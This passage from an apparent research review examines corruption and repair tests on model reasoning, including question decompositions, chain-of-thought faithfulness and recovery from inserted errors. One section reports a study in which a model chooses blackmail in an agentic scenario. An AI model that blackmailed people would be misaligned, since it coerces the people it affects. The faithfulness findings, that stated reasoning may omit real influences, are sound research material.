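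The problems in this study were chosen because the model solved each of them only some of the time. Small changes can easily affect whether the model solves such problems, so the effect sizes may not carry over to trees whose root answer is almost always right.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

An inserted error can be larger or less plausible than the errors a model makes itself. Yee and colleagues found that models recover more often from large numerical errors, so a test with large errors would make a solver look more robust than it is if its real mistakes are mostly small.

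Macar and colleagues tested whether a substitute's effect depends on its source. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as an expression of doubt or a reminder of the consequences. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they sampled new sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

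The effects of sentences from outside the context on the final decision clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones in its next lines, but it changed its plan at similar rates, after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the resampled ones. Much of the gap in final effects therefore seems to arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its original plan after a sentence that doesn't fit.

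These results concern decisions with no single right answer. The effect may be weaker in a question tree, where a subanswer is often a date or a name, and "2007" looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The problem is more likely when subanswers contain several sentences of explanation, since a new conclusion may conflict with the reasoning around it.

Inserted errors can also be too harmful. An experimenter who always chooses 2007 will get a high fatal-error fraction even if the solver nearly always errs by a year or two. The remedy is to weight each wrong answer by how often the solver gives it:

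weighted effect = sum over wrong answers w of P(w | subanswer is wrong) × effect(w)

Suppose 60% of the solver's wrong answers for the date are 1998, 25% are 2001 and 15% are 2007. Inserting 1998 or 2001 has no effect on the root answer, while inserting 2007 has an effect of 0.8. Weighted by frequency, the effect is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Weighting the three dates equally would give 0.27, and testing only 2007 would give 0.8.

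Drawing fresh answers from the solver and keeping the wrong ones produces these weights automatically. If a node is wrong 2% of the time, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 5,000 samples, but each sample reruns only that node. The experimenter then reruns the rest of the tree only for each distinct wrong answer and weights the result by how often that answer came up. Raising the temperature or using a weaker model would produce errors faster, but they might be different errors. The experimenter could also insert a chosen mix of faults, as was done with Sherlock, a system for workflows of several model calls. The result then describes the solver only to the extent that the mix matches the solver's real faults.

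Even a well-chosen mix of wrong answers can give misleading results if the experimenter inserts them at the wrong nodes. Models make more errors on hard subquestions, where the recomposing model is also less likely to know the answer. If the experimenter inserts errors mainly at easy nodes, the recomposing model can overrule many of them from memory, and the fatal-error fraction will probably be too low. Inserting errors at each node in proportion to the solver's error rate there would reduce this problem, but it requires known answers to the subquestions as well as the root question.

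### Editing errors that are already there

Another way to study natural errors is to find them in recorded reasoning and edit them. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (Bao and Carpuat, 2026) did this with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, which translated 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. In one case, Qwen's reasoning translated a chick's "down" as *plumilla*, a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and the mistake appeared in the Spanish translation.

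Bao and Carpuat had GPT-5.2 check each record of reasoning five times for errors that Qwen or Ministral had not corrected later, and they kept an error if at least three of the five judgments agreed. They found at least one error in 73% of Qwen's records and 80% of Ministral's, with averages of 3.0 and 3.6 errors per record. A test run with one inserted error and no others would therefore be unlike most of these runs.

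Bilingual annotators checked a sample of Qwen's translations and confirmed 93% of the flagged errors for Urdu but only half for Spanish, where the judge had flagged some reasonable choices. The annotators saw 84% of the confirmed errors reflected in the Spanish translations and 41% in the Urdu ones.

Bao and Carpuat then edited the reasoning, pasted it into a new prompt, and had the same model translate again with its own reasoning switched off. The table gives the share of flagged errors that each edit resolved, as a range across German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

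| Edit | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the wrong sentence as uncertain | 0–6% | 41–60% |
| Remove the sentence | 3–7% | 47–61% |
| Add a note about this error | 21–32% | 64–82% |
| Add notes about all the errors | 23–38% | 60–82% |
| Remove the sentence and redo the reasoning after it | 50–62% | 52–70% |
| Replace the reasoning with new reasoning written from a reference translation | 72–84% | 84–89% |

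Bao and Carpuat take the weak effect of small edits on Qwen as a sign that its translations don't depend much on individual reasoning steps. But the rest of the reasoning stayed in place, and a later sentence may have repeated the mistake. Removing one sentence measures only its direct effect. Redoing the reasoning comes closer to measuring the total effect, and it resolved far more errors. But this edit did more than remove the mistake, because it also told the model what the error was.

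Ministral's results are hard to interpret without a null replay. Marking a sentence as uncertain leaves the wrong claim in the text, yet it resolved almost as many errors as removing the sentence did. The warning may have worked, or many errors may have disappeared simply because the model translated again under a different prompt. A null replay would help separate these explanations by giving a resolution rate for unedited reasoning, but the published results don't include one.

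Resolving the errors also did little to improve the translations. Across these five languages, marking or removing the incorrect sentence changed COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, by at most 0.007 for either model. Redoing the reasoning lowered Ministral's score by 0.07 to 0.16, probably because the new reasoning introduced new problems. Repairing a step may not improve the final output, so an experimenter should measure both.

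Qwen's results for Urdu may support the same conclusion. Replacing the reasoning with text based on a reference translation resolved only 1 of 399 errors but raised the quality score by 0.107, the largest gain in the study. Either the translations improved a great deal while keeping nearly every flagged error, or the judge failed to detect the repairs, which would make the count of resolved errors unreliable.

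The reference-based edit also has a wider weakness as a test of individual steps, because it gives the model access to the final answer. If a repaired subanswer reveals the root answer, recomposition can copy it. A fair repair contains only the correct answer to that node's subquestion.

### Corruption and repair

The fatal-error fraction is measured by corruption, which inserts an error into a good run. The reverse test, repair, corrects an error in a bad run.

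Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, labeled the decisive step in more than 2,000 failed runs from six multi-agent systems by correcting steps in failed runs and corrupting steps in successful ones. For runs that had failed on their own, they gave a language model the whole record and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, the model proposed a small correction that was not supposed to give away the solution, and the system reran everything after it. They labeled the first step whose correction led to success. For runs that had succeeded, they corrupted randomly chosen steps one at a time until a rerun failed, then labeled the corrupted step.

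The procedure reruns each change only once and has no null replay. If a failed run has a 5% chance of succeeding on any rerun regardless of the correction, and 20 steps precede the real mistake, the chance that at least one of them wrongly gets the label is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Corrupted runs have the opposite problem, because a rerun can fail for reasons unrelated to the planted error, as the reruns by Luan and colleagues showed.

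The two halves of the data also follow different labeling rules. Suppose the procedure plants an error at step 10 of a good run and the run fails. Applying the repair rule to this failed run would mean starting at step 1 and rerunning everything after it, including step 10. The agent would probably not repeat the planted error, so the run would succeed, and step 1 would get the label instead of step 10. *AgenTracer* avoids this run-forward problem for planted errors by labeling their known location, but its search through naturally failed runs still has the problem.

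Zhang and colleagues, who first defined a decisive error in their work on Who&When, instead assume that every action after the correction is also correct. In a real rerun, an agent may make a second mistake, so an early mistake can count as decisive under their definition even when correcting it would not have saved the actual run.

Corruption and repair can give different results even if every step behaves predictably. Two new root questions about the same bands show this, assuming that recomposition uses the dates it receives. The dates in each row are for The Shins and Paramore, in that order.

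| Dates in the tree | Did both bands form before 2005? | Did either band form before 2005? |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 and 2004 (both right) | Yes | Yes |
| 2007 and 2004 (The Shins corrupted) | No | Yes |
| 2007 and 2006 (both wrong) | No | No |
| 1996 and 2006 (The Shins repaired) | No | Yes |

The correct answer to each question is Yes. For the "both" question, corrupting the date for The Shins makes a right root answer wrong, but repairing it in the tree with two wrong dates changes nothing. For the "either" question, corrupting the date leaves the root answer right, but repairing it in the tree with two wrong dates fixes the root answer. Corruption tests alone would therefore suggest that the date matters only for the "both" question, while repair tests alone would suggest that it matters only for the "either" question.

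The rule for picking a single culprit can matter too. In the "either" tree with two wrong dates, correcting either date fixes the root answer. The Who&When rule, which Liao and colleagues also follow, picks the date for The Shins if that subquestion was answered first. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robotic agents carry out laboratory experiments, instead selects the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. This rule picks the date for Paramore, because a correct date there would still have given the right answer after the wrong date for The Shins.

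## Tests on question decompositions and short reasoning chains

Much of the evidence on corruption comes from research on faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model uses the reasoning it writes out before answering (its chain of thought) or would give the same answer without it. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight collections and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

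Lanham and colleagues altered these chains in two ways. In the truncation test, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. In the added-mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake. The original model then wrote the rest of the chain and answered.

One question says that 30% of a fictional people own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, then asks what share of all the people have at least four. The right choice is 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model correctly calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. Since 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, the model could easily have picked the right answer despite the mistake.

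The score for each test is the area above a curve that plots how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. It is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it always does, so it is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over positions.

| Questions | Truncation | Added mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
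| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
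| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A mistake in the reasoning changed about half of the algebra answers but only 7% of the answers to easy science questions, 96% of which the model could answer without reasoning. The accuracy gain from reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended on it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

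Added mistakes scored higher than truncation on every task, by 0.05 to 0.11. A mistake can mislead a model in a way that missing text can't, but some of the difference may be noise, because the added-mistake test has the model write new reasoning with random sampling and the truncation test doesn't. A null replay would have measured this noise.

### Larger models and unchanged answers

Lanham and colleagues also compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often a model's answer changed when it reasoned first instead of answering directly. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, changes became rarer as the models grew and as the sums became easier. This is probably because a more capable model can already answer the question without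 writing out its reasoning.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They found a similar trend in the Llama 2 family, where the larger models' answers changed less often. Some of the smallest models in the Pythia family also seemed not to use their reasoning, but this was because they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question, even after Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer choices.

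Correcting for the small models' habit of favoring one answer letter made them look much less unfaithful. However, the corrected measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), so it may mostly reflect how capable a model is. In a decomposition tree, a recomposing model that favors one letter would look robust to wrong subanswers. Shuffling the choices is an easy way to check for this.

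### Corrupting question decompositions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied both tests to question decomposition, using 300 questions each from OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions typically require combining several facts, and those in this experiment had yes-or-no answers.

A single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, answered the questions in three ways: with an ordinary chain of thought, with subquestions and subanswers written in a single context, and with factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate context. For the corruption test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose three random steps in each piece of reasoning. For each step separately, the model wrote a mistaken version, regenerated everything after it, and answered the original question again.

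| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before corruption | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

On all four datasets, mistakes changed answers most often in factored decomposition and least often in chains of thought. Answers changed much less often on OpenBookQA than on the other three datasets.

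Similar mistakes had different effects in the examples. One question was whether Kyosuke Himuro and Boy George were both musicians from the 1980s. Replacing a subanswer with the false claim that Boy George was a politician changed the root answer from Yes to No. Another question was what it means for skunks to have a stink sack. The false subanswer was that such an animal can't smell anything, which matched one of the wrong choices. A later subanswer still supported the right choice, that other creatures avoid skunks, and the root answer stayed the same. In an ordinary chain of thought, the inserted mistake was that seeing a full moon turns people into wolves or werewolves, but two steps later the model concluded that nothing special happens.

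The three methods differed in more than their format, which makes it harder to attribute differences in the results to format. For chains of thought, the model altered a statement that might have been background information. For decompositions, it always altered the answer to a subquestion, which seems more likely to matter. Only factored decomposition included an instruction to defer to the subanswers when recomposing them, which could explain some of the difference between 28.7% and 33.6%.

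The truncation test inserts no mistakes, so it avoids the problem of unequal ones. Factored decomposition still scored highest, but decomposition in a single context scored only slightly above chain of thought. The evidence that root answers depend more on the reasoning is therefore stronger for factored decomposition than for decomposition in general.

### Why 33.6% is not a fatal-error fraction

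The 33.6% change rate for factored decomposition includes changes to root answers that were already wrong, but the published averages imply that between 19% and 41% of the right answers became wrong. Before corruption, 18.2% of root answers were wrong and 81.8% were right. If every wrong answer changed, right answers that became wrong would make up the remaining 15.4 points, or 19% of the right answers. If no wrong answer changed, they would make up all 33.6 points, or 41%.

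| Method | Change rate | Right answers that became wrong, before subtracting a null replay |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9.6% | 0–11% |
| Decomposition in one context | 28.7% | 17–34% |
| Factored decomposition | 33.6% | 19–41% |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also don't describe a null replay, so there is no baseline rate of changed answers to subtract. They sampled the new reasoning at temperature 0.8, so some root answers would probably have changed without any mistake in the reasoning. If 10% of the right answers in factored decomposition had become wrong in a null replay, the fatal-error fraction would be between 9% and 31%. For chains of thought, the same noise could explain the whole effect. The noise may also differ between methods, because factored decomposition involves many separate model calls.

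The inserted mistakes introduce a bias in the other direction. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read examples and estimated that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. The rest may have been harmless, like the date 1998 in the band tree. If two-thirds of the mistakes in factored decomposition were consequential and none of the others changed the root answer, then about half of the consequential ones changed it.

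Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The size of the effect in current models is therefore unknown, and the results from different model sizes suggest that it could be much smaller on questions this easy. The separate tests are still in use. For example, the 2026 paper *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* removes a third of the reasoning for its truncation test and has a small Qwen model write the mistakes for its corruption test.

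*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures how much corruption lowers the probability of the original answer, which is finer than checking whether the answer changes. If a mistake lowers the probability of Yes from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3, even though Yes is still the most likely answer. In a tree, this could reveal a subanswer's influence even when it is too weak to change the root answer.

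### When the reasoning already contains the answer

A chain of thought often ends by stating its answer, and a model can copy that statement without using the steps before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests how much this copying affects the results of corrupting parts of the chain, using open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Removing only the closing statement made a 3-billion-parameter model about 19 times less sensitive to corruption at the end of the chain. When correct reasoning ended with a conflicting answer, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell below 2%. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the conflicting answer 1% of the time.

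The same problem can occur in a decomposition tree. In the question about the basketball player's wife, the last subanswer is her maiden name, which is also the root answer. Replacing it tests little more than whether recomposition copies a name. *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends asking the question without reasoning, recording where the answer appears in the text, and testing every position. For a tree, this means asking the root question without subanswers, marking any node whose subanswer contains the root answer, and testing every node.

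### Edits that imply one particular answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether editing a model's intermediate results changes its final answer to the one the edit implies, and not just to a different one. It uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns intermediate results into a final answer, so each edit implies exactly one new answer. The researchers tested 12 open models at temperature zero with any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

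AVeriTeC is the task closest to a decomposition tree. In it, a model checks a claim by answering up to seven yes-or-no questions about it. Somov and colleagues flipped some of these subanswers so that the opposite verdict followed. In the other tasks, they altered a grading checklist for chemistry answers, a formal query that checks a statement against a table, or a line-by-line record of a program.

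The table shows how often the two largest models' final answers matched the intermediate results before and after an edit. The edits include inserted errors and corrections.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, before and after | Qwen3 235B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 70%, 77% | 83%, 83% |
| Checking claims with subquestions | 81%, 74% | 45%, 12% |
| Checking statements against a table | 47%, 64% | 66%, 77% |
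| Predicting a program's output | 60%, 47% | 74%, 17% |

In one example from the programming task, a short function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. If an edit changes the intermediate value from 4 to 7, the edited record implies an answer of 14. A model that still answers 8 has probably worked out the result from the program, which remains in the prompt. The larger Qwen models were especially likely to give answers that did not match the edited record.

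In the claims task, models can also reach a verdict without relying on the subanswers, because the prompt still contains the evidence behind each one. With no intermediate answers, the 12 models reached the right verdict 82% of the time on average. In the grading task, they averaged only 27% without the checklist, and the larger models usually followed an edited checklist. These results fit Lanham and colleagues' finding that a model relies less on its intermediate steps when it can find the answer another way.

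Telling a model to trust the intermediate results did not reliably make it do so. The strongest prompt called them "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow them even against common sense. With this prompt, Qwen3 8B's answer matched the checklist both before and after an edit in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%. On the claims task, the same share fell from 31% to 21%. The instruction to defer in factored decomposition may therefore affect other models quite differently.

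Somov and colleagues also let a tool apply the fixed rule, so the model only had to pass on the intermediate results. In most cases, this nearly eliminated the loss of consistency after an edit. It also made the task easier, since a model can copy a list even if it cannot or does not draw a conclusion from it. The result is therefore better evidence of how to enforce a rule than of how models use subanswers during recomposition.

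### Changing the text and changing the activations

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, also counted only changes to a predicted answer, but used invented names so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each of their 250 problems lists facts about the named entities, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six relations, writing out each step before answering. For example, given that Grunkum is Dax's teacher and Velp is Grunkum's friend, the model might have to name the friend of Dax's teacher.

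For every step, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane prepared a replacement name that led to a different final answer, and the list of facts contained everything needed to continue from that name. In the example, they might replace Grunkum with Morvi, whose friend is Tessel, and check whether the final answer changed from Velp to Tessel. This check removes much of the need for a null replay, because random variation would rarely produce the one predicted answer. They also had the model always choose its most likely next word instead of sampling.

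The researchers replaced the name in two ways. The first was a text edit, in which they wrote the new name into the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The second, activation patching, left the written name unchanged and altered how the model processed it internally. They first ran the model on the problem with one fact changed, so that it wrote the new name by itself, and saved its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) at that point. They then reran the original problem and inserted those activations where the model had written the original name.

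On Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and activation patching in 76.9%. Patching the same activations at a random position did so in 11.3%. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two methods on the same steps, 111 answers followed only the text edit and 14 followed only the patch. The gap between the methods was 20.2 percentage points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems.

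They interpret the gap as evidence that text edits overstate faithfulness. After an edit, the model can read the new name and continue from it, even if it did not rely on the written step in the original run. Part of the gap may instead come from the limits of patching, since they altered only one layer of the network at a time and had to cut some names short when the original and the replacement differed in length. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, about 5 points below the text edit.

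A wrong subanswer in a decomposition tree reaches recomposition only as text, so the text edit is the relevant test. The lower figure matters more to someone who reads a model's reasoning to learn how it got its answer.

The 88.2% is also far above the 33.6% for factored decomposition, but the two tests differ. With invented names, the model can't recall the answer from training, and every replacement implies a different answer. In the factored decomposition test, the model often knew something about the topic, and many of the inserted mistakes were probably harmless. The higher figure is therefore a better estimate of a subanswer's influence when the model has little other information than of a typical error's effect.

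Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only two small models from the same family on one kind of lookup problem. The smaller, Qwen3-1.7B, followed 67.6% of text edits and 54.8% of patches. Its rate for patches fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Only 120 of the smaller model's 250 original runs were correct and in the right format, compared with 224 for the larger model. The comparison therefore excludes more than half of the smaller model's problems, probably including many of the hardest. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

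### Two readings of a changed answer

Faithfulness researchers usually count a changed answer as a good result because it suggests that the model used its stated reasoning. But if the change made a right answer wrong, an engineer who wants a reliable tree counts it as a weakness. In the programming example, a model that answers 8 after the edit is correct about the program but unfaithful to the edited record.

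| Substitution and result | For faithfulness | For reliability |
|---|---|---|
| An inserted error makes a right root answer wrong | good | bad |
| The root answer stays right despite an error that should change it | usually bad | good |
| A corrected subanswer makes a wrong root answer right | good | good |
| The root answer stays wrong despite a correction that should fix it | bad | bad |

The second row includes "usually" because a model can read an error, use it, and then openly correct it. *ReFIne* (2025) describes this in models trained to write out their understanding of a problem, the relevant facts, and a plan before solving it. Corrupting the numbers in those sections lowered accuracy by up to 50%, but larger models lost less. They often began with the corrupted numbers, then reread the problem and identified the discrepancy. Counting only changed answers would make the larger models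 look less faithful than the smaller ones, even though the larger ones wrote out the correction.

A high change rate doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because an answer can depend on written reasoning that omits an important influence. In the experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, decomposition within a single context was far more sensitive to mistakes than chain of thought. But when the user suggested a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 29.1 points, compared with 21.3 for chain of thought, and the reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

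The added-mistake test also does poorly at identifying which individual chains are faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares the test's results with faithfulness labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. On algebra problems, the score was 54 for Llama 3.1 8B, 42 for GPT-4o, 30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11 for Qwen2.5-7B. On difficult biology questions, it was −15 for Gemini and 2 for Llama.

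*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that corrupting a reasoning step made Gemma 2 9B more confident in its answer on a set of logic problems. The reasoning clearly affected the model, but a test that recorded only whether the answer changed could have missed this effect.

Inserting errors into subanswers and correcting the model's own mistakes gives more information than either test alone. A model that ignores its subanswers will resist inserted errors but won't benefit from corrections, while a model that checks them should reject the errors and accept the corrections. Somov and colleagues found that most of their models followed inserted errors more often than corrections. However, the two tests used different questions, because intermediate results could be corrected only where the model had gotten them wrong. Those questions were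 probably harder, which may partly explain the difference.

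## Why a wrong subanswer can leave the root answer unchanged

Suppose an experimenter replaces the date for The Shins in the band tree with a wrong one, and the root answer is still Yes. There are three likely causes:

- The root answer doesn't depend on the part that changed. A date of 1998 is wrong, but it is still earlier than 2004.
- A later step corrected the error, for example by rejecting 2007 and restoring 1996.
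- The solver ignored the subanswer and answered from what it already knew about the two bands.

The cause matters because it affects how far the result carries over. A harmless date stays harmless for any model that can compare two years. A correction may disappear if a weaker model takes over the recomposition. If the solver ignores its subanswers, the root answer is only as good as the solver's own knowledge, and the rest of the tree contributes nothing. (Another subanswer that carries the same information can also protect the root answer.)

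A single substitution can't show why the root answer stayed the same. If the inserted date is 1998, all three causes lead to Yes. If it is 2007, a Yes rules out only the first. Repeating the same substitution measures the rate of wrong root answers more precisely, but it doesn't explain the right ones.

### Telling the causes apart

One test is to insert several wrong dates, from slightly wrong to absurd. The table shows the root answers to expect from each of four kinds of solver.

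| Date inserted | Accepts every date | Rejects only absurd dates | Checks every date | Ignores the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2007 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2095 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the root answer changes once the inserted date reaches 2004, the solver uses the date, and earlier dates left the answer unchanged because they lead to the same answer. If 2007 changes the answer and 2095 doesn't, the solver probably rejects implausible dates. That would match Yee and colleagues' finding that recovery from arithmetic errors is better when the errors are large. If no date changes the answer, the solver may be checking every date or ignoring them all.

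The parent's answer and text can help separate those two cases. In a deeper tree, the experimenter can first check whether the altered node's parent still gives its original answer. If it does, the error went no further along that path, and the parent's text may show why. For example, if the text rules out 2007 because The Shins released an album in 2001, the parent has corrected the error. A parent that returns only a letter would need an instruction to write out its reasoning for this test. That could make it more careful, so the null replay needs the same instruction.

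Even if the solver's text never mentions an error, comparing it with the text from null replays may help show whether the solver ignored the date or detected the error. A solver that ignores the date should write much the same thing whether the date is 1996 or 2007, while one that detects the error is more likely to express doubt or add a calculation.

The experimenter can test whether the solver relies on memory by hiding the original question or using invented facts. For example, the experimenter could replace the names in the root question and the subanswers with "Band A" and "Band B". If 2007 now produces No instead of Yes, the earlier answer relied on knowledge of the real bands. This test doesn't show whether the solver used that knowledge to correct the date or ignored the date and answered from memory. But it does show that the right answer came from outside the tree, and that the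 tree may be less robust on subjects the model knows less about.

### Recovery in long reasoning traces

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, recover from most disruptions to that reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They took a model's correct reasoning, cut it off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways. The same model then continued from each altered text eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

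By this measure, the models recovered almost completely in most cases. Early interventions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. After one wrong step 30% of the way through a logic problem, the smallest model answered correctly 63.4% of the time, and the others 94.2% to 99.8%. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, the smallest model answered correctly 45.6% of the time, and the others 84.9% to 99.1%.

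Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the one that started it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it took over reasoning that the smallest model had begun. The smallest model was robust on 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own reasoning. This suggests that a strong recomposing model in a tree could recover from errors by weak models below it, at least on questions it can answer itself.

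The experiment included only problems that every model had already solved, and each problem stayed in the prompt, so a model could often work out the answer again. Models would probably recover from a wrong subanswer less often on problems near the limit of their ability.

Some of the inserted steps may also have been harmless. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. In the published example of a wrong step, the new number equals both 500 plus the original and nine times the original minus 12. This step is correct and leads to the right answer, 64, although the model that wrote it was instructed to make it false.

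### Doubt and the cost of recovery

von Recum and colleagues link recovery to expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". A language model classified the 20 sentences after each intervention by whether they questioned the earlier reasoning. In unaltered reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most interventions and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in continuations that reached the right answer.

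Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded all the reasoning up to the cut, the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell to 7.6%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other intervention. The researchers conclude that the rewording removed a style that helps models correct themselves. But some paraphrases also changed the content. GPT-5.1 checked 100 paraphrases from each subject and judged 7% of those in mathematics and 8% of those in logic not equivalent to the original.

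Adding doubt directly is a better test of whether doubt causes recovery. On the logic problems, the researchers appended the word "Wait" after each intervention. This raised the share of robust cases by up to 20.5 percentage points when the inserted text began an unrelated line of thought, but by less than one point after a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. Still, the evidence that doubt helps is stronger for unrelated lines of thought than for wrong steps.

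Recovery can also make the reasoning much longer. The table shows how the length changed, leaving out the inserted text itself.

| Intervention | Mean of the nine models | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +50% | +6% |
| Paraphrase of the reasoning so far | +28% | −37% |
| Random characters | +86% | +18% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +229% | +158% |
| Wrong step | +58% | +16% |
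| False mathematical fact | +64% | +20% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | +96% | +35% |

The increases of more than 200% come from Wikipedia text. After a wrong step, the typical model wrote only 16% more. The mean is higher mainly because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote 390% more. It also wrote 404% more after a correct step, so the error probably had little to do with the increase. The correct step is the closest thing to a null replay in this experiment. Compared with that, recovering from a wrong step added a median of about 10 percentage points to the amount written.

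### Late errors in short solutions

In shorter chains of thought, late errors can do more harm than early ones. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered single steps in solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They changed a number slightly or replaced an operator with its opposite, such as plus with minus. Qwen2.5-7B, which usually solves these problems in two to five steps, then continued from the altered step.

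| Steps in the solution | Altered step | Steps left | Type of error | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | number | 14.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | operator | 17.91 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | number | 29.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | operator | 43.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | number | 51.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | operator | 56.78 |

A wrong number in the last step of a four-step solution lowered accuracy by 51.69 points, compared with 14.64 points for one in step 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that as a model generates more steps, it increasingly follows its earlier reasoning and stops checking it for errors. Their method, ASCoT, therefore checks later steps more strictly.

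A simpler explanation is that late errors leave fewer steps in which to correct them. The drops in the table get larger as the number of remaining steps falls. The step number alone doesn't predict them nearly as well, since the drop from an error in step 2 ranged from 14.64 to 43.97 points, depending on the length of the solution. In the four-step solutions, each additional step after the error roughly halved the drop.

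An error in the last step can change the final answer because the model has no later calculation in which to correct it. In one example, a baker has 90 cookies left and bakes 30 more, but the altered last step gives the total as 115, which becomes the final answer. When the error was in the first step of the same problem, the model recalculated and reached the correct total of 120.

### Does room for correction explain the conflict?

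Late errors were very harmful in the short solutions but not in the long reasoning traces, and room for correction can explain the difference. A reasoning model can keep writing after an error, even one that comes 90% of the way through its original trace. If models became more committed as they went along, late interventions should have been the most harmful in the long traces too. The same argument counts against relative position as the cause, although relative position predicts the order of the six drops above as well as the number of steps left does.

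Other differences between the two experiments could also contribute to their different results. The models were trained differently, and von Recum and colleagues excluded every problem that any of their models had failed. Their main measure can also miss occasional failures, because a model that recovers 80% of the time on a problem has a 94% chance of getting at least five out of eight answers right. The measure can't explain the whole difference, however, since most of their models also had high average accuracy after a wrong step.

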